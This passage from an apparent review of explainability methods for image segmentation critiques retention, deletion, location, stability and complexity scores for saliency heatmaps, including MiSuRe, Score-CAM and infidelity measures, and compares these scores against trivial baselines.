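A retention test blanks out everything except the highlighted pixels and measures how much of the segmentation remains. It is the reverse of a deletion test and in effect one step of an insertion test, with the heatmap threshold the researcher chooses determining which pixels are kept.

The pixels that are enough for a prediction can differ from the pixels that the prediction is sensitive to, as in the earlier example of the train carriages. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for image classifiers.

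### Cutting an image down to what is enough

*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* is by Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, who also proposed Seg-XRes-CAM. MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", makes a heatmap by running retention tests until it finds a small region that is enough for the model.

The program starts with the predicted mask of one class, such as a dog. It blacks out everything outside the mask, has the model segment what is left, and uses Dice to compare the new predicted mask with the original one. If Dice is 0.9 or lower, the program widens the kept region by about three pixels on every side and tries again. It stops once Dice exceeds 0.9, and the kept region is then called the sufficient region.

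A second stage then shrinks this region. Every pixel gets a value between 0 and 1, by which the program multiplies its brightness. Over 100 steps, the program adjusts these values, which form the mask $M$, to solve

$$\min_{M}\;\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{u}|M_u|+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(M)+1-\sum_{i\in\{0,c\}}\alpha_i\,\mathrm{Dice}_i\big(f(x_s\odot M),f(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original image with $N$ pixels, and $x_s$ the image cut down to the sufficient region. The first term rewards small regions. The total variation, TV, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The Dice terms reward agreement with the original prediction for both the target class $c$ and the background (0). After each step, the program sets any value below 0.2 to zero.

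An earlier method, *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, also looked for the smallest region that preserves a prediction. Its context explanations always left the object visible, so they could show which surroundings the model needed but not how much of the object it needed.

### Why one number is not enough

A retention score is easy to maximise, because a heatmap that keeps the whole image leaves the prediction unchanged. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for classifiers in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, using a fake method that highlights every pixel except the one in the top left corner. When the VGG-16 classifier was given just the highlighted content of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, its confidence fell by an average of 0.15%. It fell by 26% with Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, and by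 66% with Grad-CAM.

*Visual attribution for deep learning segmentation in medical imaging* (Mullan and Sonka, 2022) uses two measures. "Prediction preserved" is how well the model segments the image when only the highlighted content remains, and "image preserved" is the percentage of pixels kept. A good heatmap scores high on the first and low on the second. Suppose one heatmap keeps 60% of an image and scores 0.92 on prediction preserved, while another keeps 10% and scores 0.85. The user learns far more about what the model needs from the second heatmap, because it preserves almost as much of the prediction with a sixth of the pixels.

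Combining the two measures into one score fixes how much accuracy can be given up for a smaller region. For classifiers, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) proposed log(*a*) − log(*p*), where *a* is the share of the image kept, *p* is the probability of the class, and lower is better. With Dice in place of *p*, the two heatmaps above score −0.43 and −2.14, which ranks them sensibly. But a heatmap that keeps 5% of the image and has a Dice of only 0.45 scores −2.20, the best of the three, even though it loses more than half of the segmentation.

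Poppi and colleagues suggested a different combination, the harmonic mean of three quantities: how little the heatmap highlights, how much confidence remains, and how similar the heatmap is when recomputed on the masked image. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) got an undeservedly high score with a map that assigns 0.5 to almost every pixel. Multiplying an image by this map only halves its brightness, but the score is calculated as if half the image had been removed. If dimming the image changed neither the classifier's confidence nor the map, the combined score would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Score-CAM scored between 0.75 and 0.82 in Poppi and colleagues' tests. Reporting the two measures separately, with every pixel either fully kept or fully removed, avoids both problems.

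### Results for MiSuRe

Hasany and colleagues use both measures and call the first "Dice explained", but they divide the number of kept pixels by the size of the predicted object rather than the size of the image. A ratio of 1 means that the heatmap keeps as many pixels as the object contains.

The experiments used three kinds of image: artificial "Triangle" images, COCO photographs, and slices of abdominal CT scans with eight organs or vessels to label. In the Triangle images, small pictures of clothing lie on a blank background, and the model must segment only the three that form a triangle. The test sets contained 150, 181 and 400 images, respectively. Each cell below gives Dice explained, then the ratio of kept pixels to object pixels.

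| Images and model | MiSuRe | RISE, cut at 0.2 | RISE, cut at 0.4 | Seg-Grad-CAM, cut at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, U-Net | 0.965 / 0.63 | 0.995 / 26.07 | 0.984 / 5.83 | 0.665 / 27.38 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | 0.810 / 0.22 | 0.883 / 9.20 | 0.639 / 3.01 | 0.693 / 5.47 |
| CT, U-Net | 0.797 / 11.43 | 0.935 / 319.11 | 0.656 / 120.76 | 0.431 / 254.47 |
| CT, TransUNet | 0.775 / 12.61 | 0.920 / 299.55 | 0.595 / 118.08 | 0.102 / 89.36 |

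RISE with the lower cut-off preserves the most in every row, but it does so by keeping far more of the image. On the CT slices, raising its cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers Dice from about 0.93 to between 0.60 and 0.66. The same heatmap can therefore score well or poorly depending on the cut-off.

MiSuRe keeps by far the fewest pixels, which is unsurprising because it searches directly for a small region with a high Dice, while RISE and Seg-Grad-CAM optimise neither size nor Dice. As with region masking on the deletion test, the method resembles its own evaluation, so the table is weak evidence that MiSuRe is more faithful than the other two. The table does show that a small region can be enough for a high Dice, since finding one such region proves that it exists.

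In photographs, DeepLabV3 could recover most of an object from about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains. In one example, the heatmap for a train shows little except its boundary. For CT, the heatmaps cover whole organs and some of the surrounding tissue. Hasany and colleagues suggest that the model needs more context here because organs often resemble the tissue around them, but they say this requires further investigation.

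### Did the model see the photograph or the mask?

Such thin regions may also work because the model is responding partly to a shape created by the masking. MiSuRe begins by blacking out everything outside the predicted mask, so the edge between picture and black already traces the outline that the model is supposed to find. The second stage can then brighten and darken individual pixels.

The experiments with other settings make this more plausible. With a very small learning rate, which limits how much each step can change the mask, the region hardly shrinks. On photographs it then kept 3.48 times as many pixels as the object and had a Dice of 0.58. With the chosen learning rate, the ratio fell to 0.22 but Dice rose to 0.81. Throwing away most of the remaining pixels made the segmentation much better. Some of those pixels may have confused the model, but the optimiser may also have found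 a pattern that the model responds to. (The low starting value is odd in itself, since the first stage should have stopped only above 0.9. Hasany and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

The finding that the model needs fewer pixels than the object contains depends on a very fine mask. On photographs, a mask of 112 by 112 values gave almost the same Dice as one of 224 by 224 (0.808 against 0.810), but the coarser mask kept 1.58 times as many pixels as the object contains, and the finer one kept 0.22 times as many. The result also depends on λ, the weight on small regions. Increasing λ tenfold cut the ratio of kept pixels to object pixels to 0.06 and lowered Dice to 0.75, so there is no single minimal region.

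A simple control would be to fill the kept region with flat grey or with texture from another photograph. If the model still outlined a train, the region's shape would account for much of the prediction. To avoid this problem, Dabkowski and Gal score a rectangular crop, whose edges reveal little about the object's shape. Trędowicz and colleagues fill the discarded area with a mixture of a blurred and a distorted copy of the same image, partly to reduce such artefacts.

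### Small organs and large ratios

The CT ratios are averages, so small organs can inflate them. The masks contain 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so a heatmap can keep 319 times as many pixels as an organ contains only if the organ covers fewer than 158 pixels. If the ratio were 1 for four large organs and 53 for one tiny piece of aorta, the average would be 11.4, about the same as MiSuRe's result for U-Net. A median would better represent the typical organ.

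Hasany and colleagues also found that the ratio falls as organs and everyday objects get larger, and concluded that models need relatively more of the image to segment small objects. The ratios support this, but a model could produce them while treating objects of all sizes the same way. If a model always needs a margin of 10 pixels around an object, it needs 4 times the object's area for a square of 20 by 20 pixels, but only 1.44 times for a square of 100 by 100.

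Hasany and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict whether the model's mask would have a Dice above 0.9 with the annotated mask. Its inputs were Dice explained, the pixel ratio and the number of times the first stage had widened the region. It worked well for the left kidney, with an AUC of 0.98, and less well for the pancreas, with 0.72. Such predictions would be useful in a clinic, where new scans have no annotation. But the ratio depends on the object's size, and small objects are often harder to segment, so a classifier given only the size of the predicted mask might do nearly as well. They don't report this comparison.

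### Six methods on aerial images

MiSuRe tests the regions it finds itself. Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, applied retention and deletion tests to six existing heatmap methods on aerial images of buildings. They had posted the same results in October 2025 under the title *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation*.

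All six methods use the network's feature maps. Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM change how Grad-CAM turns gradients into weights. Ablation-CAM, as in the study of peaches, switches feature maps off one at a time. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the model's score for the remaining content, so it already contains a small retention test. Eigen-CAM uses no gradients and highlights the dominant pattern in the network's features.

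Hammoud and colleagues cut each heatmap at 0.4 and altered the image in three ways:

- They removed the highlighted pixels.
- They kept only the highlighted pixels.
- They kept the highlighted pixels together with all the pixels of the buildings, taken from either the annotated or the predicted mask.

The third strategy keeps the whole house visible, so context such as the road beside it can still help the model. If the house were hidden, a heatmap that highlights only the road would fail, even if the model relied on the road.

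On the intact image, the model found 93.6% of the annotated building pixels and had an IoU of 0.89. The first results column shows how far that percentage fell after removal, in percentage points, and a larger fall is better. For the two IoU columns, higher is better.

| Method | Fall after removal | IoU, highlighted pixels only | IoU, highlighted and annotated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 44.5 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
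| Grad-CAM++ | 18.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8.0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.9 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.9 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Score-CAM comes first on every test. Eigen-CAM comes last on removal but second on both retention tests. Using the predicted mask instead of the annotated one barely changes the last column, which makes sense because the two masks mostly overlap.

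Parts of the paper's text contradict its tables, so the figures here come from the tables. For example, when the model is given only the highlighted pixels, Score-CAM's precision is 0.94 in the text but 0.29 in the table. (Precision is the share of pixels labelled building that are building.) The text also describes Score-CAM as having the highest precision and recall after the highlighted pixels are removed, but in the table it has the lowest of both. Lower values are better on that test, so Score-CAM still ranks first.

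### Second place with a broken segmentation

Eigen-CAM's second place is less impressive than it seems, because the model found only 47% of the building pixels when it saw just the pixels Eigen-CAM highlighted. This was the lowest share of the six methods; with Grad-CAM, the model found 55%. Eigen-CAM had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM because the model wrongly labelled 40% of the non-building pixels as building, compared with 73% for Grad-CAM.

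Both segmentations are very poor. The tables imply that the image has 262,144 pixels, of which buildings cover 52,821, so a model that labelled every pixel as building would have an IoU of 0.20. When only the highlighted pixels were visible, the model's IoU was lower than that for every method except Score-CAM.

The model probably did not detect convincing evidence of buildings all over the ground. A mostly blank image is very different from the aerial images in its training data, and Gipiškis had already found that a network can treat a black square as part of an object. The building study doesn't report what replaced the removed pixels or how many images it used. The total of 262,144 pixels exactly matches one 512 by 512 image, so the counts may describe a single image or an average.

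### What the IoU compares

The IoU that Hammoud and colleagues report cannot be a localisation score, although they describe it as the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the annotated mask. That overlap would be the same in every strategy because each heatmap is the same, but Grad-CAM's IoU is 0.81 after removal and 0.14 when the model sees only the highlighted pixels.

The third strategy also shows that the IoU must compare the annotated mask with the model's new output on the altered image, not with the kept area. Hammoud and colleagues kept the whole annotated mask in this strategy, so the kept area contained every building pixel. Its recall, the share of annotated pixels included, would be exactly 1, but the recall values in the table range from 0.58 to 0.86. Comparing the mask with the new output also fits their description of feeding the masked image back into the model.

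MiSuRe's Dice explained compares the new output with the model's original prediction instead of the annotation, which can change which heatmap scores higher. For example, a house and shed might together cover 100 pixels, of which the model originally finds only the 60 belonging to the house. If one heatmap leads the model to find the same 60 pixels again, its Dice with the original prediction is 1, but its IoU with the annotation is 0.6. If a second heatmap leads the model to find the shed as well, the IoU rises to 1 but the Dice falls to 0.75.

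The first heatmap better explains what the model originally did, including its mistake. The second scores better only because the annotation is the reference. The choice of reference probably matters little in the building study, because the model's original IoU was already 0.89, but it could matter a lot for a model that makes many mistakes.

### The area nobody reported

Cutting every heatmap at 0.4 can leave highlighted areas of different sizes, because one method may give most of an image values above 0.4 and another hardly any of it. Hammoud and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, but they report results only for 0.4 and don't give the size of the highlighted area.

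This could explain much of the removal result. If a random heatmap covered half the image, and the model stopped labelling the covered roof pixels as building but was otherwise unaffected, the share of building pixels found would fall by about 47 points. With a random heatmap covering a twentieth of the image, it would fall by about 5 points. These falls are close to those for Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM, although neither random heatmap contains any information about the model. Score-CAM may well have found more important pixels than the others, but without the areas nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from covering more roof.

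A larger highlighted area can also help on a retention test, because the model receives more of the original image. One method could therefore score best on both removal and retention just by highlighting the most pixels. In an earlier study of building images, *Extending CAM-based XAI methods for Remote Sensing Imagery Segmentation*, Gizzini, Shukor and Ghandour (2023) were surprised by how far the scores fell when they kept only the highlighted pixels. They attributed the drop to how much of the image they had masked.

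Researchers could fix this by keeping the same shares of top-ranked pixels for every method, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and including random heatmaps of the same size. The third strategy also needs a control image that keeps only the buildings. Even with every building pixel visible, the model found only 58% of them with Grad-CAM and 86% with Score-CAM. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that the surroundings contribute significantly to accurate predictions. They may be right, but the blank areas could also have disrupted the model, and without the control it is unclear whether the highlighted surroundings helped at all.

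### Certain but wrong

The 2023 study scored the third strategy differently. Gizzini and colleagues kept the highlighted pixels together with the target pixels and measured the model's uncertainty about the target with entropy:

$$E_{ij}=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{ijl}\log P_{ijl},$$

where $P_{ijl}$ is the probability of class $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ and $L$ is the number of classes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it considers all classes equally likely. A smaller increase over the intact image counts as better.

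Score-CAM did best again, with an increase of 34%, and Eigen-CAM came last, with 71%. In the later study, Eigen-CAM ranked second by IoU under the same strategy. The metric may not be the only reason for this difference, since the studies may also differ in other ways, such as the exact dataset and cut-off. Eigen-CAM's rank on removal also changed, from third in 2023 to last in the later study.

Entropy has a weakness here, because it doesn't depend on whether the model is right. With two classes, a roof pixel has an entropy of 0.08 whether the model assigns a probability of 99% to building or to ground. A heatmap that made the model miss every building with high confidence would get an excellent score. The percentages also exaggerate the differences, because the average entropy on intact images was only 0.0009. An increase of 71% brings it to about 0.0015.

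Gizzini and colleagues nevertheless took Eigen-CAM's last place as evidence that entropy is the better metric, partly because Eigen-CAM's heatmap also looked poor to them. Their argument therefore relies partly on judging heatmaps by eye, which the metrics were supposed to replace.

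## Street scenes and brain vessels: scores for location, stability and simplicity

Deletion and retention tests run the model on altered images, which takes time and can make its predictions unreliable. Many researchers also score the heatmap itself by whether it lies on the object, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, and how concentrated it is. Two studies applied several of these scores to segmentation, one for street scenes and the other for blood vessels in the brain.

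### Three scores for location

The simplest location score is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced for image classifiers. A heatmap scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies on an annotated object of the right class, and the final score is the average hit rate across classes. The study allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object because some heatmaps were only seven cells across.

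The study also scored a trivial baseline that always points at the centre of the image. On 4,952 VOC photographs, this baseline hit the object's bounding box 69.5% of the time, while layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method, scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On COCO, where the study used annotated masks instead of boxes, the baseline scored 27.7%.

Some papers report pointing-game scores without this baseline. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) calls its pointing-game score on skin lesions "objective evidence of faithfulness". But a hit shows only that the highest-scoring pixel lies on the lesion, and lesions are usually near the middle of the photograph.

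The second score, heat share, uses the whole heatmap. If $h_u$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $u$, with no negative values, and $T$ is the annotated region, then

$$\text{heat share}=\frac{\sum_{u\in T}h_u}{\sum_{u}h_u}.$$

Heat share is the same as relevance mass accuracy. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the energy-based pointing game and reports it for 500 ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes. The heat share was 63.7% for Score-CAM, 48.1% for Grad-CAM, 41.3% for plain gradients and 36.3% for RISE.

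RISE may have come last because its importance values are average class scores, which are positive even for irrelevant pixels. This can lower its heat share even when it ranks every object pixel above the rest. Suppose 10 object pixels have a value of 0.6 and the other 90 pixels have 0.4. The heat share is 6/42, or about 0.14. Subtracting 0.4 from every pixel raises it to 1 without changing their order.

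Heat share also depends on the size of the object. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a heat share of 0.03 for a tumour that covers 3% of the scan and 0.55 for a car that covers 55% of the photograph. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore divide heat share by the fraction of the image that the object covers, so a uniform heatmap always scores 1. On this scale, Grad-CAM scored 1.65 on brain tumours and 1.53 on VOC photographs.

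The third score is the IoU between the annotated mask and a mask made from the heatmap by keeping the pixels above a cut-off, often half the heatmap's maximum. Unlike the other two, this score measures whether the heatmap covers the whole object. All three count heat outside the annotated mask as an error, even if the model relies on the object's surroundings.

### One grid, three rankings

In this heatmap of 16 cells, the annotated object occupies the four bold cells:

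$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{6}&0&0\\ \mathbf{6}&\mathbf{6}&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The hottest cell is in the bottom right, so this is a miss in the pointing game. The object contains 24 of the 34 units of heat, a heat share of 0.71. A cut-off of 5, half the maximum, leaves five cells. Four of them are on the object, so IoU is 4/5 = 0.8.

The table compares this heatmap with two others for the same object.

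| Heatmap | Pointing game | Heat share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid above | Miss | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10 in one object cell, 0 elsewhere | Hit | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 in every object cell, 4 elsewhere | Hit | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Heat share and IoU rank the three heatmaps in opposite orders. IoU also depends on the cut-off. Lowering it to 3 reduces the IoU of the last heatmap from 1 to 0.25, because all 16 cells now count as highlighted. Raising it to 7 reduces the IoU of the first heatmap to 0, because only the cell in the bottom right remains.

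Real heatmaps can show the same conflict. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested its method with and without subtracting the heatmap for "not an elephant", for example, from the heatmap for "elephant". With the classifier GoogleNet, the subtraction raised the pointing-game score on COCO from 43.6% to 53.8%. The study also drew a box around each thresholded heatmap on ImageNet photographs and counted an error if the box's IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. The subtraction raised this error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. It probably leaves only the most distinctive parts of an object, which helps with pointing but not with covering the whole object.

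### Four methods on a street scene

Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024) compared Grad-CAM, LIME, feature ablation and plain gradients in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*. Feature ablation replaces parts of the image and records how the output changes. They first tested two pretrained networks, DeepLabV3 and FCN, on 122 street photographs from Zurich. They chose cars and people as target classes because the networks segmented these best, although DeepLabV3's IoU was only 0.63 for cars and 0.23 for people.

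The evidence about heatmaps is much thinner than the 122 photographs suggest. The paper describes selecting one street scene for the explanations, and doesn't say which network they explain. The scores cover four properties:

- **Efficiency** is the running time.
- **Robustness** is the average change in the heatmap's mean value when the photograph becomes brighter or darker.
- **Localisation** compares the annotated mask with the pixels whose values are between 0.8 and 1, after rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1.
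- **Complexity** is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same value and close to 1 when a few pixels have all the heat.

Each cell below gives the result for cars, then for people, except for running time, where the paper gives one figure.

| Score | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds (lower is better) | 18 | 4 | 144 | 117 |
| Change in mean value (lower is better) | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.043 / 0.022 | 0.194 / 0.389 | 0.199 / 0.351 |
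| Relevance rank accuracy (higher is better) | 0.001 / 0.003 | 0.472 / 0.287 | 0.929 / 0.640 | 0.929 / 0.640 |
| False positive rate (lower is better) | 0.125 / 0.167 | 0.026 / 0.096 | 0.079 / 0.334 | 0.079 / 0.334 |
| Gini index (higher is better) | 0.793 / 0.722 | 0.302 / 0.242 | 0.327 / 0.128 | 0.258 / 0.159 |

Plain gradients were by far the most stable and the most concentrated, but their relevance rank accuracy was almost zero. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller call this "significantly off target", which may misread the score. They note that a heatmap marking every pixel as highly important would get a perfect score of 1. This implies that their version measures how much of the object is highlighted, unlike the usual one, which fixes the number of top-ranked pixels in advance.

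The paper gives no formula for the false positive rate, but the values for plain gradients, 0.125 and 0.167, match 1/8 and 1/6. They would result if only eight pixels passed the cut-off for cars and six for people, with one outside the mask each time. The accuracy of 0.001 also fits, since seven highlighted pixels would be 0.1% of a car area of 7,000 pixels, a plausible size in a 512 by 256 image. If so, most of the highlighted pixels were on the right objects, and accuracy was low because a few extreme gradients set the scale and left almost every other pixel below 0.8.

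The robustness result is also hard to interpret. The measure compares only mean values, so a heatmap that moved entirely from one car to another could score a perfect 0. Concentrated heatmaps also score better because their means are low to begin with. If the mean changes by 10%, a heatmap with a mean of 0.5 scores 0.05, while one with a mean of 0.03 scores 0.003. LIME and feature ablation were the least stable methods in the street scene, but *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation in remote sensing, reports that LIME was among the most reliable in a study that measured changes in the whole heatmap.

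LIME and feature ablation can both switch whole regions of an image on and off, which may explain why their location scores are identical. If they used the same regions, and the same ones passed the cut-off, the scores would have to match.

Mastroianni and Sager-Müller ranked Grad-CAM first, followed by feature ablation and LIME, and dropped plain gradients because the heatmap was hard to interpret. They preferred Grad-CAM partly for how its heatmap looked, including how it highlighted the road as well as the cars. None of their scores measures faithfulness, so the ranking does not show which heatmap best reflects what the network used.

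### Infidelity and sensitivity

*TorchEsegeta* (Chatterjee, Das and colleagues, 2021) scored heatmaps for a segmentation model by infidelity and sensitivity, two measures from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019). *TorchEsegeta* appeared before the work of Mastroianni and Sager-Müller, who believed theirs was the first evaluation of several explanation methods for segmentation.

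Infidelity compares the change that a heatmap predicts with the change that occurs. If $\Phi$ is the heatmap, $f$ the region score, $x$ the image and $I$ a random amount to subtract from the image, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term multiplies each pixel's change by its importance and adds up the results. The term in square brackets is the actual fall in the score. Lower infidelity is better. Suppose two pixels have a brightness of 1 and importance values of 0.5 and 0.2. Blacking out the first should lower the score by 0.5 but lowers it by 0.4, a squared error of 0.01. Blacking out both should lower it by 0.7 but also lowers it by 0.4, a squared error of 0.09. If the two alterations are equally likely, infidelity is the average squared error, 0.05.

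The result depends on the choice of alterations. Yeh and colleagues prove that plain gradients are optimal when the alterations are tiny changes to single pixels. Blacking out one pixel at a time favours occlusion, and a particular way of choosing random groups of pixels favours Shapley values. This dependence resembles the later "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps with low infidelity help people. Each image combined a picture of a bird or frog with a caption, and one classifier relied on the picture while another relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw heatmaps and guessed which half a classifier used. They were correct 47% of the time with plain gradients (infidelity 0.55), 53% with integrated gradients (0.35) and 88% with a heatmap built to minimise infidelity (0.00). This order supports the measure, but the first two results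 are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The third heatmap also had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues knew that the evidence filled one half of the image and built the heatmap by altering either the left or the right half.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap when the image changes by no more than a small amount $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\big\|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\big\|.$$

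The vertical bars denote the size of a difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. No program can try every altered image $y$, so researchers use a random sample, which can miss the worst case. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for instance, uses 50 noisy copies of each image and divides the change by the size of the original heatmap.

Low sensitivity is desirable only up to a point, because a faithful heatmap may have to change when the model's output changes abruptly. In the ImageNet experiments of Yeh and colleagues, the heatmap built to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but the highest sensitivity, 1.33. Plain gradients had an infidelity of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 1.16.

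The two measures do not always conflict, however. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered sensitivity to 0.59 and infidelity slightly, to 0.24. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can improve both under certain conditions. They recommend lowering sensitivity only if doing so does not raise infidelity.

### Vessels in brain scans

Chatterjee and colleagues wrote software that applies many explanation methods to two- and three-dimensional segmentation models. They tested it on three versions of U-Net that label blood vessels in detailed MRI scans of the brain. The third version, which was trained on slightly deformed scans, was the most accurate. The researchers scored the explanations by infidelity and sensitivity because no correct heatmaps exist to compare them with.

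For models that choose between classes, the software assigns each voxel to the class with the highest score, then reduces the output to one number per class. In the text, this number is the sum of the voxels' scores, but in the formula it is the number of voxels. This matters for gradient methods because a count changes only when a voxel's label does, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The software presumably sums the scores.

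Each cell below gives infidelity in units of $10^{-17}$, then sensitivity. Lower is better for both. Deconvolution is a close relative of guided backpropagation.

| Method | U-Net | U-Net MSS | U-Net MSS, deformed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 5.87 / 1.156 | 2.08 / 0.917 | 0.26 / 0.831 |
| Deconvolution | 32.0 / 1.210 | 26.2 / 1.188 | 14.8 / 1.140 |
| Plain gradient | 195 / 1.171 | 154 / 1.197 | 12.3 / 1.153 |

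Guided backpropagation scores best on both measures with every network, but the infidelity values are suspiciously small. Even the largest corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00000004 in the predicted change. The usual 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a change that small in a number near 1, and the region score, a sum over thousands of vessel voxels, is probably much larger than 1. The score may therefore not have changed measurably.

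In that case, the best prediction is no change, so the heatmap with the smallest values gets the best infidelity score, and a blank heatmap would score a perfect 0. Chatterjee and colleagues don't report the infidelity of a blank heatmap, what alterations they used or how many scans they tested, so their results are weak evidence that guided backpropagation is more faithful. The method also has a poor record on classifiers, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps hardly changed when they scrambled the network's weights.

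The sensitivity values suggest that the heatmaps were unstable, if the software divided each change by the size of the original heatmap. On that scale, replacing a heatmap with an equally large one that shares no highlighted voxels gives a value of √2 (about 1.41). Most results are between 1.1 and 1.2, so the worst alteration changed the heatmap almost as much as such a replacement would.

Chatterjee and colleagues also scrambled the weights of their networks and compared heatmaps from four methods by eye. The heatmaps faded, and those from Guided Grad-CAM disappeared at the first stage, although Adebayo and colleagues had found this method largely insensitive to scrambling in classifiers. Because the new result comes from example images, it does not show whether the difference is general. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that vessels without heat might indicate where the segmentation is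 wrong, which would be useful to a radiologist, but they did not test this. They also left asking clinicians whether the heatmaps help for future work.

### What counts as simple

Complexity scores reward heatmaps that concentrate on a few pixels. If $h_{(1)}\le\dots\le h_{(n)}$ are the heatmap's values in ascending order, the Gini index from the street study is

$$G=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n}i\,h_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{(i)}}-\frac{n+1}{n}.$$

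Another common score is the entropy of the heatmap, which *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation in computer vision, attributes to Samek and colleagues. It divides each value by the total to get a share $p_u$, then computes

$$H=-\sum_{u}p_u\log_2 p_u.$$

Lower entropy means a simpler heatmap. On a grid of 16 cells, a heatmap with one hot cell has an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.94. A heatmap with four equally hot cells has an entropy of 2 and a Gini index of 0.75, and a uniform heatmap has an entropy of 4 and a Gini index of 0.

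*Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification* (2022), which explains classifiers of radar images, uses the size of the heatmap's image file instead and calls it "XAI entropy". This choice can reverse the ranking of two heatmaps. A plain-gradient heatmap with scattered bright dots has a higher Gini index than a blurry Grad-CAM heatmap, but the dots may compress badly, so the Grad-CAM heatmap probably makes a smaller file.

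Gizzini and colleagues proposed an entropy score for images of buildings in *Extending CAM-based XAI methods for Remote Sensing Imagery Segmentation*. It measures the model's uncertainty, so it is not a complexity score despite its name. A heatmap that highlights the entire image is the opposite of simple, yet it would score better than any of the real methods did, because it leaves the model's input unchanged and so raises uncertainty by 0%.

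Simplicity is a questionable goal for segmentation. If a heatmap highlights exactly the object and gives every pixel there the same value, its Gini index is 1 minus the fraction of the image that the object covers. A heatmap for a bus covering 40% of the photograph scores 0.60 and one for a distant pedestrian covering 1% scores 0.99, even though the two explanations may be equally good.

### Trivial heatmaps that score well

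It is easy to do well on each of these scores without explaining the model. The table uses the earlier grid, with the object in the top left, and assumes that the predicted mask matches the annotated one exactly. For sensitivity, it also assumes that small changes to the image leave the predicted mask unchanged.

| Heatmap | Pointing game | Heat share | IoU | Sensitivity | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
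| Same value everywhere | No single hottest cell | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| One hot cell, always in the top left | Hit | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Copy of the predicted mask | Hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant heatmap is optimal for sensitivity. A heatmap with one fixed hot cell is just as stable and has the highest Gini index possible in this grid, but it would score poorly on location if the object were elsewhere.

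The copied mask is the most troublesome of the three because it explains nothing but does well on every score in the table. It also changes from image to image, as a real explanation does, and would pass the weight-scrambling test.

A heatmap that copies the model's predicted mask has the same IoU with the annotated mask as the model itself. For the building model that Hammoud and colleagues tested, the copy would score 0.89. For DeepLabV3 on the Zurich photographs, it would score 0.63 for cars and 0.23 for people. Location scores therefore partly measure how accurate the model is. If a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, a heatmap that correctly highlights the shadow gets an IoU of 0.

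An uninformative heatmap is less likely to score well on infidelity, which compares the heatmap with changes in the model's output. A constant heatmap predicts the same fall in output wherever a patch of a given size and brightness is removed, and each wrong prediction worsens its score. But this works only if the alterations change the output, which is doubtful for the brain scans.

Reporting scores for trivial heatmaps alongside those for real ones would make all these scores easier to interpret. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) does this for classifiers, using the pointing game and a deletion test, in which lower scores are better. Pointing at the centre scored 27.8% on the pointing game and 0.235 on the deletion test. Guided backpropagation scored 39.1% and 0.142, and Grad-CAM scored 54.2% and 0.141. Both real methods beat the centre on both tests. Grad-CAM hit the object far more often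 than guided backpropagation, but their deletion scores were almost identical.

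## Evidence outside the object: lesions, traffic scenes and planted cues

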